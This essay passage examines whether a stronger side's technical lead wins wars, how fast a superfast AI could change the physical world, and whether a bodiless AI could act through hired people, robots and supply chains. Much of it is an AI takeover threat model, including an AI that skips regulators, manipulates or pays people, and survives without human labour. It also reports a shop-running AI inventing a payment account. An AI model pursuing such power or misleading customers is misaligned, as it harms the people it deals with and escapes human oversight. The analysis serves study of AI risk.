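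### How Vietnam and Afghanistan outlasted stronger armies

A weaker side can win without ever beating the stronger army if it makes victory slow and expensive. Suppose victory is worth *V* to the stronger side, each year of fighting costs it *c*, and its chance of winning in any year is *p*. On average it will fight for 1/*p* years, so it should carry on only if

*V* > *c*/*p*

If *V* is 10, *c* is 1 and *p* is 20%, the expected cost is 5 and the war is worth fighting for the stronger side. If the defenders scatter and *p* falls to 5%, the expected cost rises to 20, and the stronger side should leave even though it would probably win eventually. Better weapons for the defenders have the same effect by raising *c*. The defenders can bear much higher costs because they are fighting for their own country.

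In Vietnam, American troops usually destroyed the regular units they met in open battle. The North Vietnamese learned to fight so close to the Americans that they could not call in aircraft or artillery without hitting their own men, and put more effort into guerrilla war in the South. American firepower then killed many civilians and turned others against the government it was meant to protect. The United States also bombed the North from 1965 to 1968 to make it stop supporting the guerrillas. The Soviet Union and China supplied the North with anti-aircraft missiles, guns and fighter aircraft. The bombing seems to have strengthened the resolve of the North's people.

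Some American methods worked better. The Marines stationed small platoons in villages alongside local militia, then patrolled outwards until the protected areas met. Arreguín-Toft points out that this was slow and reminded villagers that their own government could not protect them. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon with tanks and artillery in 1975.

Arreguín-Toft writes that American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969. This seems overstated, because the North launched a large conventional invasion in 1972. But he is right that the American public had expected a quick victory, and that delay did more damage than any single defeat.

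The Soviet Union had a similar experience in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. Its troops could take almost any valley with helicopters and armour, but the guerrillas came back when the troops left. The guerrillas had bases in Pakistan and weapons from the United States, China and several Muslim countries. From 1986 the Americans gave them Stinger missiles, which one person can carry and fire at a helicopter. How much the Stingers mattered is disputed, since Soviet leaders were already looking for a way to withdraw. But the missiles let people who could not have built a guided weapon use one against a superpower.

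The United States overthrew the Taliban government in about two months in late 2001, a quick victory that the publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft (2005) contrasts with the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan after a decade. But the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, after fighting for much of the intervening twenty years with rifles and homemade bombs, and with a refuge in Pakistan. The Afghan army had American aircraft and vehicles, but it relied on foreign contractors to keep many of them working, and it collapsed soon after the contractors and foreign troops withdrew. The Taliban captured much of its equipment.

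### When the stronger side accepts mass killing

The United States had nuclear weapons that it did not use in the Vietnam War. Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The warheads could have killed everyone in Vietnam, but the United States wanted villagers to be loyal to the government in Saigon, which the warheads could not achieve. The war therefore shows the limits of a power that wanted obedience and accepted some restraint. A side that needed nothing from the inhabitants would not have to win their loyalty.

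Guerrillas depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their farms and families within its reach. In 1900, after Britain had captured one of their capitals, the Boer commanders in South Africa decided to fight on as guerrillas, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. Britain put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Many thousands of black Africans died in separate camps. The Boers surrendered in 1902. But Britain wanted a colony that would run itself, and in 1910 the former Boer general Louis Botha became the first prime minister of a self-governing South Africa.

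Arreguín-Toft concludes that barbarism can win a war but "invariably backfires" when the aim is long-term political control. His best example is Algeria, where French troops used torture to break the rebel network in Algiers in 1957. News of the torture turned French opinion against the war and stiffened Algerian resistance, and Algeria became independent in 1962. But "invariably" is too strong. In the Caucasus, Russia spent decades fighting Muslim mountain peoples who ambushed its columns from the forest. It won in 1859, after cutting down much of Chechnya's forest and shelling the mountain strongholds. Russia still rules Chechnya, though it has had to fight there several times since.

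Killing many people does not guarantee victory either. The Soviet war in Afghanistan killed perhaps a million Afghans and drove millions more abroad, where the guerrillas found recruits in the refugee camps. The Dupuy Institute describes a survey of research that found no clear, direct relationship between civilian casualties and success against insurgents.

Extermination differs from brutal occupation. In the 1750s China's Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, a Mongol people of Central Asia, by massacre and enslavement, while smallpox killed many more. Their state never recovered, and the land is still part of China. Between 1904 and 1908 German troops in what is now Namibia killed most of the Herero people, many of them by driving them into a desert, and settlers took their land. Germany lost the colony in 1915 to a South African army, not to the Herero. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that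 their data probably miss insurgent societies that states destroyed entirely, so counts like theirs may make resistance look safer than it was.

These cases support the reply quite strongly. Voters who tire of a war and villagers who withhold information protect the weaker side only if the stronger side cares about voters or needs villagers. An AI that needed no human cooperation would have less reason to stop, so the American failure in Vietnam offers little reassurance about such an AI. But the Qing had large armies, local allies and an epidemic to help them destroy the Dzungars, not just technology. An exterminator also has to find its victims, and it loses the food, labour and repairs they would have provided. Germany could feed and arm its troops from home, but its settlers soon wanted the labour of the surviving Herero.

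### Which leads last

In the 1880s and 1890s Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought large numbers of modern rifles and some artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy's own. At Adwa in 1896 his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. Menelik also had the larger army, but his purchases had denied Italy most of the advantage in weapons that Kitchener's British-led army had at Omdurman two years later.

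Italy returned in 1935 with mustard gas and hundreds of aircraft, and took the Ethiopian capital within eight months. Ethiopia could buy rifles but not an air force with the pilots and mechanics to run it. Even so, Italy never fully controlled the countryside, and British and Ethiopian forces drove it out in 1941.

A technical lead is most likely to last if it is large, hard to copy or buy, and decisive before rivals adapt. Britain's lead in Sudan met these conditions well enough. The Khalifa, Sudan's ruler, had no powerful foreign supplier, and British-led troops killed him in 1899, little more than a year after the Battle of Omdurman. The conditions are harder to meet against a major power, which can make its own weapons or arm the people another power is attacking.

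A new weapon is usually scarce while only one side has it. The United States had no nuclear rival in 1946, but it had only nine bombs. By the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had begun to build its own.

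## How fast can a fast-thinking mind change the physical world?

The United States had few atomic bombs in 1946 partly because its plants produced plutonium and enriched uranium slowly. Physicists who thought a thousand times faster might have designed better plants, but they would still have had to wait for somebody to build them. A *physical bottleneck* is a step, such as an experiment or a construction job, that faster thinking does not shorten. How much a fast mind could do in a year depends on how many of these steps it cannot avoid.

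### The case for speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about two billion cycles. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, more than a million times slower than signals in optical cables. He defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, such a system could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

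One step of thought may take a machine billions of operations, so the hardware figures do not show that it would think a million times faster than a person. Current language models write dozens of times faster than people type, which is a large advantage but far less than a millionfold. With enough computers, people can also make a thousand copies of a trained system within hours, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train.

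Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains why extra copies of a mind cannot fully replace speed. Many discoveries have to come in sequence because they depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. He thinks this is why Intel did not double its research staff to get new chips twice as fast. A thousand copies of a mind can work on separate problems, but only a faster mind can speed up a chain of thoughts in which each depends on the last. Even so, he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware.

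Growth has sped up before, notably when human culture began to change faster than genes. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that animal brains doubled in size about every 30 million years. The human world then doubled every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each change made growth between 67 and 250 times faster. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

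Three changes are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the doubling is measured first in brains and then in human population and wealth. But farms and factories are physical, so the history is a good reason to doubt that the material world has one natural pace. It doesn't show how quickly the next change could happen.

### How much can a mind infer from little data?

A mind that needed fewer observations would spend less time waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about people far cleverer than us who receive a message from the sky at one bit per second. Within five hours they notice that it nearly repeats itself and begin to work out that it consists of pictures. They eventually infer the physics of the senders' world, although the senders, who think far more slowly, don't realize they are revealing so much.

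The story's most famous claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The pseudonymous blogger titotal quotes the passage in full in an essay testing it. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, which is much weaker than saying the machine would know the theory was true.

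Three webcam frames of a falling apple could not show whether general relativity or Newton's theory is right. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 22 millimetres by the third frame. The two theories' predictions for its motion differ by roughly one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom. Three frames can't test even Newton's theory alone, because some choice of starting point, speed and constant acceleration will fit any three positions. A brilliant mind might include the right theory among its guesses, but it would need other observations to pick it out.

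*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, criticises the broader belief that a good enough mind needs hardly any data. But a real AI would have far more than three frames of video. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky stresses that a modern machine would start with huge stores of existing data, and he compares it to a civilisation in a locked box, drawing every possible inference from what it receives.

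He also predicted that if pure thought could work out the shapes of proteins, molecular nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom) was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes in 2020, and six years later nobody has such nanotechnology. This is only modest evidence against him, because he was imagining a superintelligence that would go on to use the predictions, which AlphaFold can't do. AlphaFold does show that old data can contain much more than people have got out of it, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century determining.

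### Five causes of delay

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is very optimistic about what AI could do for science, but he also expects a lot of waiting. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and considers what would slow its progress. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his argument, lists the five factors he identifies: the time experiments take, missing data, complexity, human constraints and physical law.

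A trial testing whether a cancer drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years, however quickly somebody analyses the results. In particle physics, progress is more often limited by missing data, because testing theories that differ only at very high energies requires an accelerator that nobody has built. Yudkowsky similarly says that if every astronomer thought twice as fast, they would mostly still be held up by limited telescope time.

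Complexity limits weather forecasting because tiny errors keep growing. If they double every two days, instruments 1,000 times as accurate add only about 20 days of useful forecast. Human constraints include laws, habits and fear, which Amodei thinks have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight far more than any lack of knowledge. A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there in real time.

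These limits are not equally firm. A signal cannot reach Mars faster than light, but engineers can work around the delay by building a rover that steers itself. Rules also slow only those who obey them. Amodei is mainly discussing cures and economic growth, where companies need permission and patients must be kept safe. An AI trying to seize power would not wait for a drug regulator's approval, so his essay may overstate the delay in the case that worries Yudkowsky.

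Amodei expects AI to get around many of the limits over time. He predicts that it could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That would be roughly a tenfold speed-up, far less than the factor of 10,000 in Bostrom's example.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would speed up only part of its work. The same reasoning applies to a project that mixes thinking with physical work. If a share *p* of the time goes on steps that become *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

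1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of time that speeds up | Speed-up if *s* = 10 | Speed-up if *s* = 1,000 | Ceiling, however large *s* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Suppose a project takes five years of thought and five years of experiments. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in less than two days, but the project still takes just over five years. Making the mind a million times faster would save less than two more days. To finish much sooner, the mind has to cut the time spent on experiments.

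By this formula, Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require AI to eliminate at least 90% of the calendar time that biology now takes. Much of that time goes on planning, reading, waiting for funding, and running experiments that a better-informed scientist would have skipped. The share *p* can therefore be much larger than the share of the working day that scientists spend thinking.

Moderna's Covid vaccine shows the opposite extreme. The company's scientists settled on its design within about two days of getting the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Designing it instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months.

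### Ways around the bottleneck

The formula treats the physical steps as fixed, but a clever mind would try to change them, for example by running experiments at the same time. Suppose an engineer has to find the right one of 1,024 settings, and each test shows whether the right setting is higher or lower. If she tests one setting at a time and halves the range with each test, she needs ten rounds. With 31 tests per round she needs two, and with 1,023 tests she needs one. But the two-round plan takes 62 tests instead of ten, so it uses more equipment and materials to save time. Running tests at the same time doesn't work if she has to see one result before she knows what to test next.

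Simulation can replace some experiments entirely when the underlying rules are known and a computer can work through them, but it is less helpful with living things. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, told Hall for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that some results are much easier to check than others. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but somebody has to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out whether it does what a model predicted. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that machines can still run only a fairly limited range of real-world experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder.

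Choosing better experiments should help a great deal in fields where most experiments fail. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. A mind that could predict which drugs would succeed might get ten times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, although each trial would still take as long as it does now.

Redesigning the task can save even more time. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. The makers of covid vaccines beat it by overlapping the stages of their trials and starting production before they knew the results, and the spread of the virus also shortened the trials. Most of the time saved came from spending money that might have been wasted. But somebody had to have the idea and persuade governments to pay for it, so good thinking can shorten physical work even when it can't replace it.

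Yudkowsky argues that most research has room to speed up. Laboratories that close overnight must be waiting for their researchers more than for their instruments, since otherwise somebody would keep the instruments running. I think he is right that research could speed up, but by less than his argument needs. A laboratory that is open eight hours a day could get three times as much use out of its equipment, not a thousand times as much, and cell cultures already grow while the researchers sleep. He adds that once instruments became the main cause of delay, people would invest in faster ones, but he concedes that building them is slow compared with rewriting an algorithm.

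### What AI has done to the pace of research

AI research suits a fast mind better than almost any other work, because its experiments run on computers. The most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up this research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

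METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models relies on a combined index of test scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

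METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence against the case for delay, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

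Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and he uses a model in which

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. With the same computers, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its progress, and 1,000 times as much labour would bring only a 45-fold gain. Unlike Amdahl's formula, this one has no ceiling, because extra thought can always make up for some missing computing power.

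Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for them, and that after accounting for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This result depends partly on how the extra computing power is counted, since AI may be the reason the company bought it. Still, the pace of even this research depends on chips, which have to be made in factories.

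Scientists in other fields report smaller gains. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. A scientist who works 40 hours a week and puts all the saved time back into research would get about 21% more work done. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

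We would expect a growing backlog if AI speeds up ideas more than tests. It isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a scientist with time to test five ideas can choose better from 50 than from ten. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers found the scientists through online panels, which may attract keen users of AI. People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves. In a METR trial of tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes signs that later models speed programmers up, though METR no longer considers that kind of trial reliable.

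Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of self-assessment. Researchers gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, an AI programming agent. After six months, these scientists had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. This is consistent with a bottleneck later in the research process. But six months is a short time to finish a paper, and the two groups did not differ much in their use of AI, with 42% of those given free access using it for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

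Scientists also don't yet use AI for most of what they do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Present gains are therefore a poor guide to what is possible. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for wider use, in which output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities and rises 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. Biology and chemistry gain less because of their laboratory work. These are calculations from assumptions rather than forecasts, but it is striking that even an AI company's scenario for completely automating thought gives no more than about a 16-fold increase.

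### How fast could factories copy themselves?

A mind that controlled robots could use them to build more robots, and then physical work might grow exponentially too. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is one of the few attempts to quantify this, though Davidson and Hadshar call it a "rough research note". They expect industrial growth to take off later than AI growth and to be slower. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. Building a robot also takes longer than training or copying a program.

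They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by telling each one exactly what to do next. They estimate that this doubles output per worker, that better management of firms triples output, and that moving people into manual jobs doubles it again. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. These factors are guesses. The tripling in particular assumes that bad management, rather than a lack of machines or materials, holds most firms back.

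Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. The third stage is nanotechnology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

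A simple model shows where a figure of one year could come from. Suppose the existing machines produce new machines worth a fraction *r* of their own value each year, all of these go into further growth, and nothing wears out. If each new machine takes *L* years to build and install, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

and the doubling time is 0.693/*g*. With *r* = 0.7 and no delay, the machines double in about a year. A one-year delay raises that to about 19 months, and a two-year delay to two years. Construction time therefore matters a lot, even if the factories themselves are very productive.

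Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to shorten as production grows, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each one after it takes 20% less time. The tenth takes about seven weeks, and the first ten take about four and a half years in total. If the pattern never stopped, an infinite number of doublings would fit into five years. That is impossible, so growth must eventually hit limits, and those limits matter more than the initial speed.

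Single products have grown at something like this pace before. The United States made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 86,000 in 1943, which is a doubling every 13 months. But it did this by converting car factories and moving workers from other jobs, and the economy as a whole less than doubled between 1940 and 1944. A self-copying industry could not take factories and workers from the rest of the economy for long, because it would have to make its own steel, chips, motors and power stations.

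### Energy, materials and construction

Robot production is currently growing much more slowly. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it doubles about every three years on average. Epoch AI thinks output can't rise much above current trends until new factories open. Most components do not seriously constrain production. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The supply of reducers currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, around 30 times present output, though Epoch AI expects this limit to rise.

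These figures imply that manufacturers now make about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. If that number doubled every year, it would take about 17 years to build one for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. The wait would be shorter if human workers first built up the supply, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, or if other kinds of machine did most of the work. Even with a fast doubling time, output would stay low for the first few years because the starting number is so small.

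Raw materials also cause delays. A new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, partly because it needs permits, roads, power lines and digging. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Builders can use faster-setting mixes, and a determined planner could skip the permits, but there are many such delays, and an industry could not copy itself in a month without eliminating nearly all of them.

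Energy sets a firmer limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output, 13 doublings of output would take it past that. Heat would become a problem much sooner. After six doublings, if the power came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. More efficient machines or moving industry into space would delay this.

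But six doublings is still a 64-fold increase, which is more than enough to upset the balance of power. Suppose one party starts with 1% of the world's output and doubles it every year, while everyone else together doubles theirs every 15 years. The first party would match the rest of the world combined in about seven years. That is extremely fast by the standards of economic history, but rivals could still have time to copy the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb in four years.

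## Can a mind without a body get physical work done?

A self-replicating industry needs a first generation of machines, and a mind without a body cannot build them. On the strictest reading of "technology alone", such a mind cannot even pick up a stone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei asks whether his "country of geniuses" could take over the world, and calls its lack of a body the best possible counterargument.

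He answers that the geniuses could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build their own. In a footnote, he adds that they could also manipulate or pay people to do physical work. He doubts that physical presence matters much, because people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

Somebody can order a house from another continent without touching a brick. But the builder starts work because he trusts the bank, the courts and the customer's reputation. An AI that hired a builder would need some of that trust too, which at present comes from the person or company that backs the AI.

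### Working through people

Small shops have provided some of the most detailed public tests of whether an AI can direct human workers. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold goods from a fridge and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The AI chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

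The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the AI only promised to keep the request in mind. It told people to pay into an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Apart from that last promise, these mistakes had nothing to do with lacking a body and would have lost a human shopkeeper money too.

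Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a better-run business with newer models, records of what each item had cost, and branches in New York and London. Weekly losses largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the AI to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also installed a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline, but it granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, probably because it was the same model and had the same weaknesses.

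People still had to rescue the business. One employee talked the shopkeeper into announcing that a colleague had won an election for chief executive. Another had to warn the AIs that an onion contract they were about to make was illegal in the United States. The shopkeeper also could not pay for anything directly, so a human checked every purchase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* similarly found that none of the company's business agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff.

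In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the lab signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It also wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after people at the lab told it to look up its own rules, and they made the final decision.

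The company's café in Stockholm has a different agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. It also arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). But it then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it forgot the bread. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, because it can't take an old order into account after that order drops out of view.

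Neither business makes money. The café spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget within about a month and took in $5,700. By November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded its revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). The San Francisco store's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 after about five months, according to an SFGate article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, the remaining money would last another seven or eight months.

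The losses are weaker evidence than they look, because many shops with human managers also fail, nobody ran a matching shop with a human in charge, and stronger models than Luna's now exist. An AI that needed money could also sell software, which it is much better at than running a shop. The forgetting is a more serious weakness, because physical projects last for months and their manager has to remember what has already arrived.

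For the larger question, it matters more that the workers lose nothing by disobeying the AI, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. One San Francisco clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. He sometimes ignores its requests, including repeated ones to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster. He also calls Luna a "decent manager".

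These trials support part of Amodei's answer by showing that an AI can recruit strangers and direct them in ordinary work when a company openly backs it. The trials did not test whether people would obey an AI without a company's backing, or one whose orders would harm others.

### Operating machines that already exist

Robots would let an AI do without some of these workers. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees who were not robotics experts into two teams and asked each team to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it finished six, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

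Claude helped most with getting a laptop to exchange data with the robot, which sounds trivial. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method because of a false claim online, and was stuck for so long that the organisers gave it a hint. But the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

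A comparison of two teams on a single day is too small to estimate precisely how much Claude helps. All the participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have been unusually helpless. In a more striking follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked by itself except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and the move to each new task.

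| | Time for the four tasks that everyone finished |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Less than a year earlier, the best Claude model could not even connect to the robot without help. But Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it roughly towards home, but it could not correct the ball's course as it rolled. The human volunteers could do this with a hand-held controller after some practice, but they couldn't write a program to do it either. One researcher with more robotics experience did write one, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably manage it with more time and better software around them.

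The AI was extremely fast at writing code but poor at making the constant small adjustments needed to control a moving object. However quickly the AI writes code, the robot still needs time to push the ball across the floor.

Automated laboratories avoid much of this difficulty because engineers have already reduced the physical work to a few standard movements. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots mixed the ingredients, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. After six rounds and roughly 36,000 reactions, the protein cost about 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. People still had to handle the chemicals and oversee the procedures.

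The laboratory could test so many recipes because each test used the same equipment and differed only in its ingredients. Experiments in many other areas of science vary more, so they are harder to automate.

### How reliable are robots?

Factories already contain more than four million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are very dependable because engineers arrange for each part to arrive in the same place at the same angle every time. An AI that took over such a robot would have an arm set up to do one task well, such as welding one model of car door. General-purpose robots are meant to handle unfamiliar objects and untidy rooms, but they fail more often.

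Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding during eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They worked for about 1,250 hours, loading about 72 parts an hour. The company's target was to place more than 99% of the parts correctly. At that pace, a 1% error rate would mean a mistake about every 83 minutes. The forearm broke down more than any other hardware component, and human engineers redesigned it.

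Reliability matters so much because most jobs have many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *q*, and any failure ruins the job, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability

*P* = *q*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes 90% of ten-step jobs but only 37% of hundred-step jobs. To finish 90% of the longer jobs, it needs to succeed at about 99.9% of steps, which means making a tenth as many errors. This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the job, so it is too harsh on a robot that can notice a dropped screw and pick it up again. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot trained partly on its own mistakes had made espresso for more than half a day and succeeded about nine times in ten at most of the tasks in its tests. That is impressive for a robot, but a café with that failure rate would probably still want a human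 nearby.

Some robots rely on human operators from the start. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have staff remotely steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. This evidence is about a year old and the field is changing quickly, so it is a poor guide to what robots will do in 2030. But it suggests that, for now, an AI relying on general-purpose robots would also rely on people to rescue and repair them.

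Getting new machines built depends at first on the other two routes, human workers and existing machines. An AI could design a better robot on a computer, but someone else's workshop would have to make the first one. Davidson and Hadshar's forecast of self-copying factories likewise starts with a stage in which AI directs human labour. Anthropic also points out that controlling a robot is a different skill from designing and improving one, and the tests with the robot dog covered only control.

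### Electricity, chips and repairs

Sceptics object that even an AI with plenty of working robots would depend on people. Its computers need constant electricity, cooling and replacement parts, all of which rely on long supply chains that people staff. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and it buys from thousands of suppliers. An AI that lost these people would have to rely on its stock of spare parts.

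Figures Meta published in 2024 allow an estimate of how long the stock of chips might last. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 220 of them caused by faulty processors or their memory. At that rate, there would be around 1,490 such faults a year, equal to 9% of the chips. If every such fault ruined a chip and nobody replaced any, the share still working after *t* years would be 0.91ᵗ, and half the chips would be gone in a little over seven years.

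This is a rough calculation. The chips might last longer, since many faults clear when somebody restarts the machine. Software also handled nearly all of Meta's interruptions, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times. But a failed pump or transformer could stop the whole building much sooner. An AI would therefore probably need to secure power and cooling first, and it might have years to work out how to make new chips.

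A mind without a body would not have to preserve all of modern industry, since most factories and farms exist to serve eight billion people. But chip-making is hard to shrink. A plant that makes a thousand advanced chips needs most of the same machines and pure chemicals as one that makes a million, and people or robots have to make those too.

The dependence objection is strong against the idea that an AI could soon kill everyone and carry on by itself, but much weaker against the idea that an AI could rule. The Spanish ruled much of the Americas while depending on the labour of the people they conquered. Power station workers have leverage over an AI only if they can stop work together and bear the consequences, which might include losing electricity themselves.

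It therefore helps to separate three things that an AI might do, because each needs different physical means.

| Outcome | What the AI needs | How long it needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining influence | Communication, money, and people or firms willing to act for it | Throughout |
| Causing great harm | Access to something dangerous, or people who have it | Until the harm is done |
| Surviving without human labour | Its own power, chips, repairs and machines that make machines | Only until it can replace them all |

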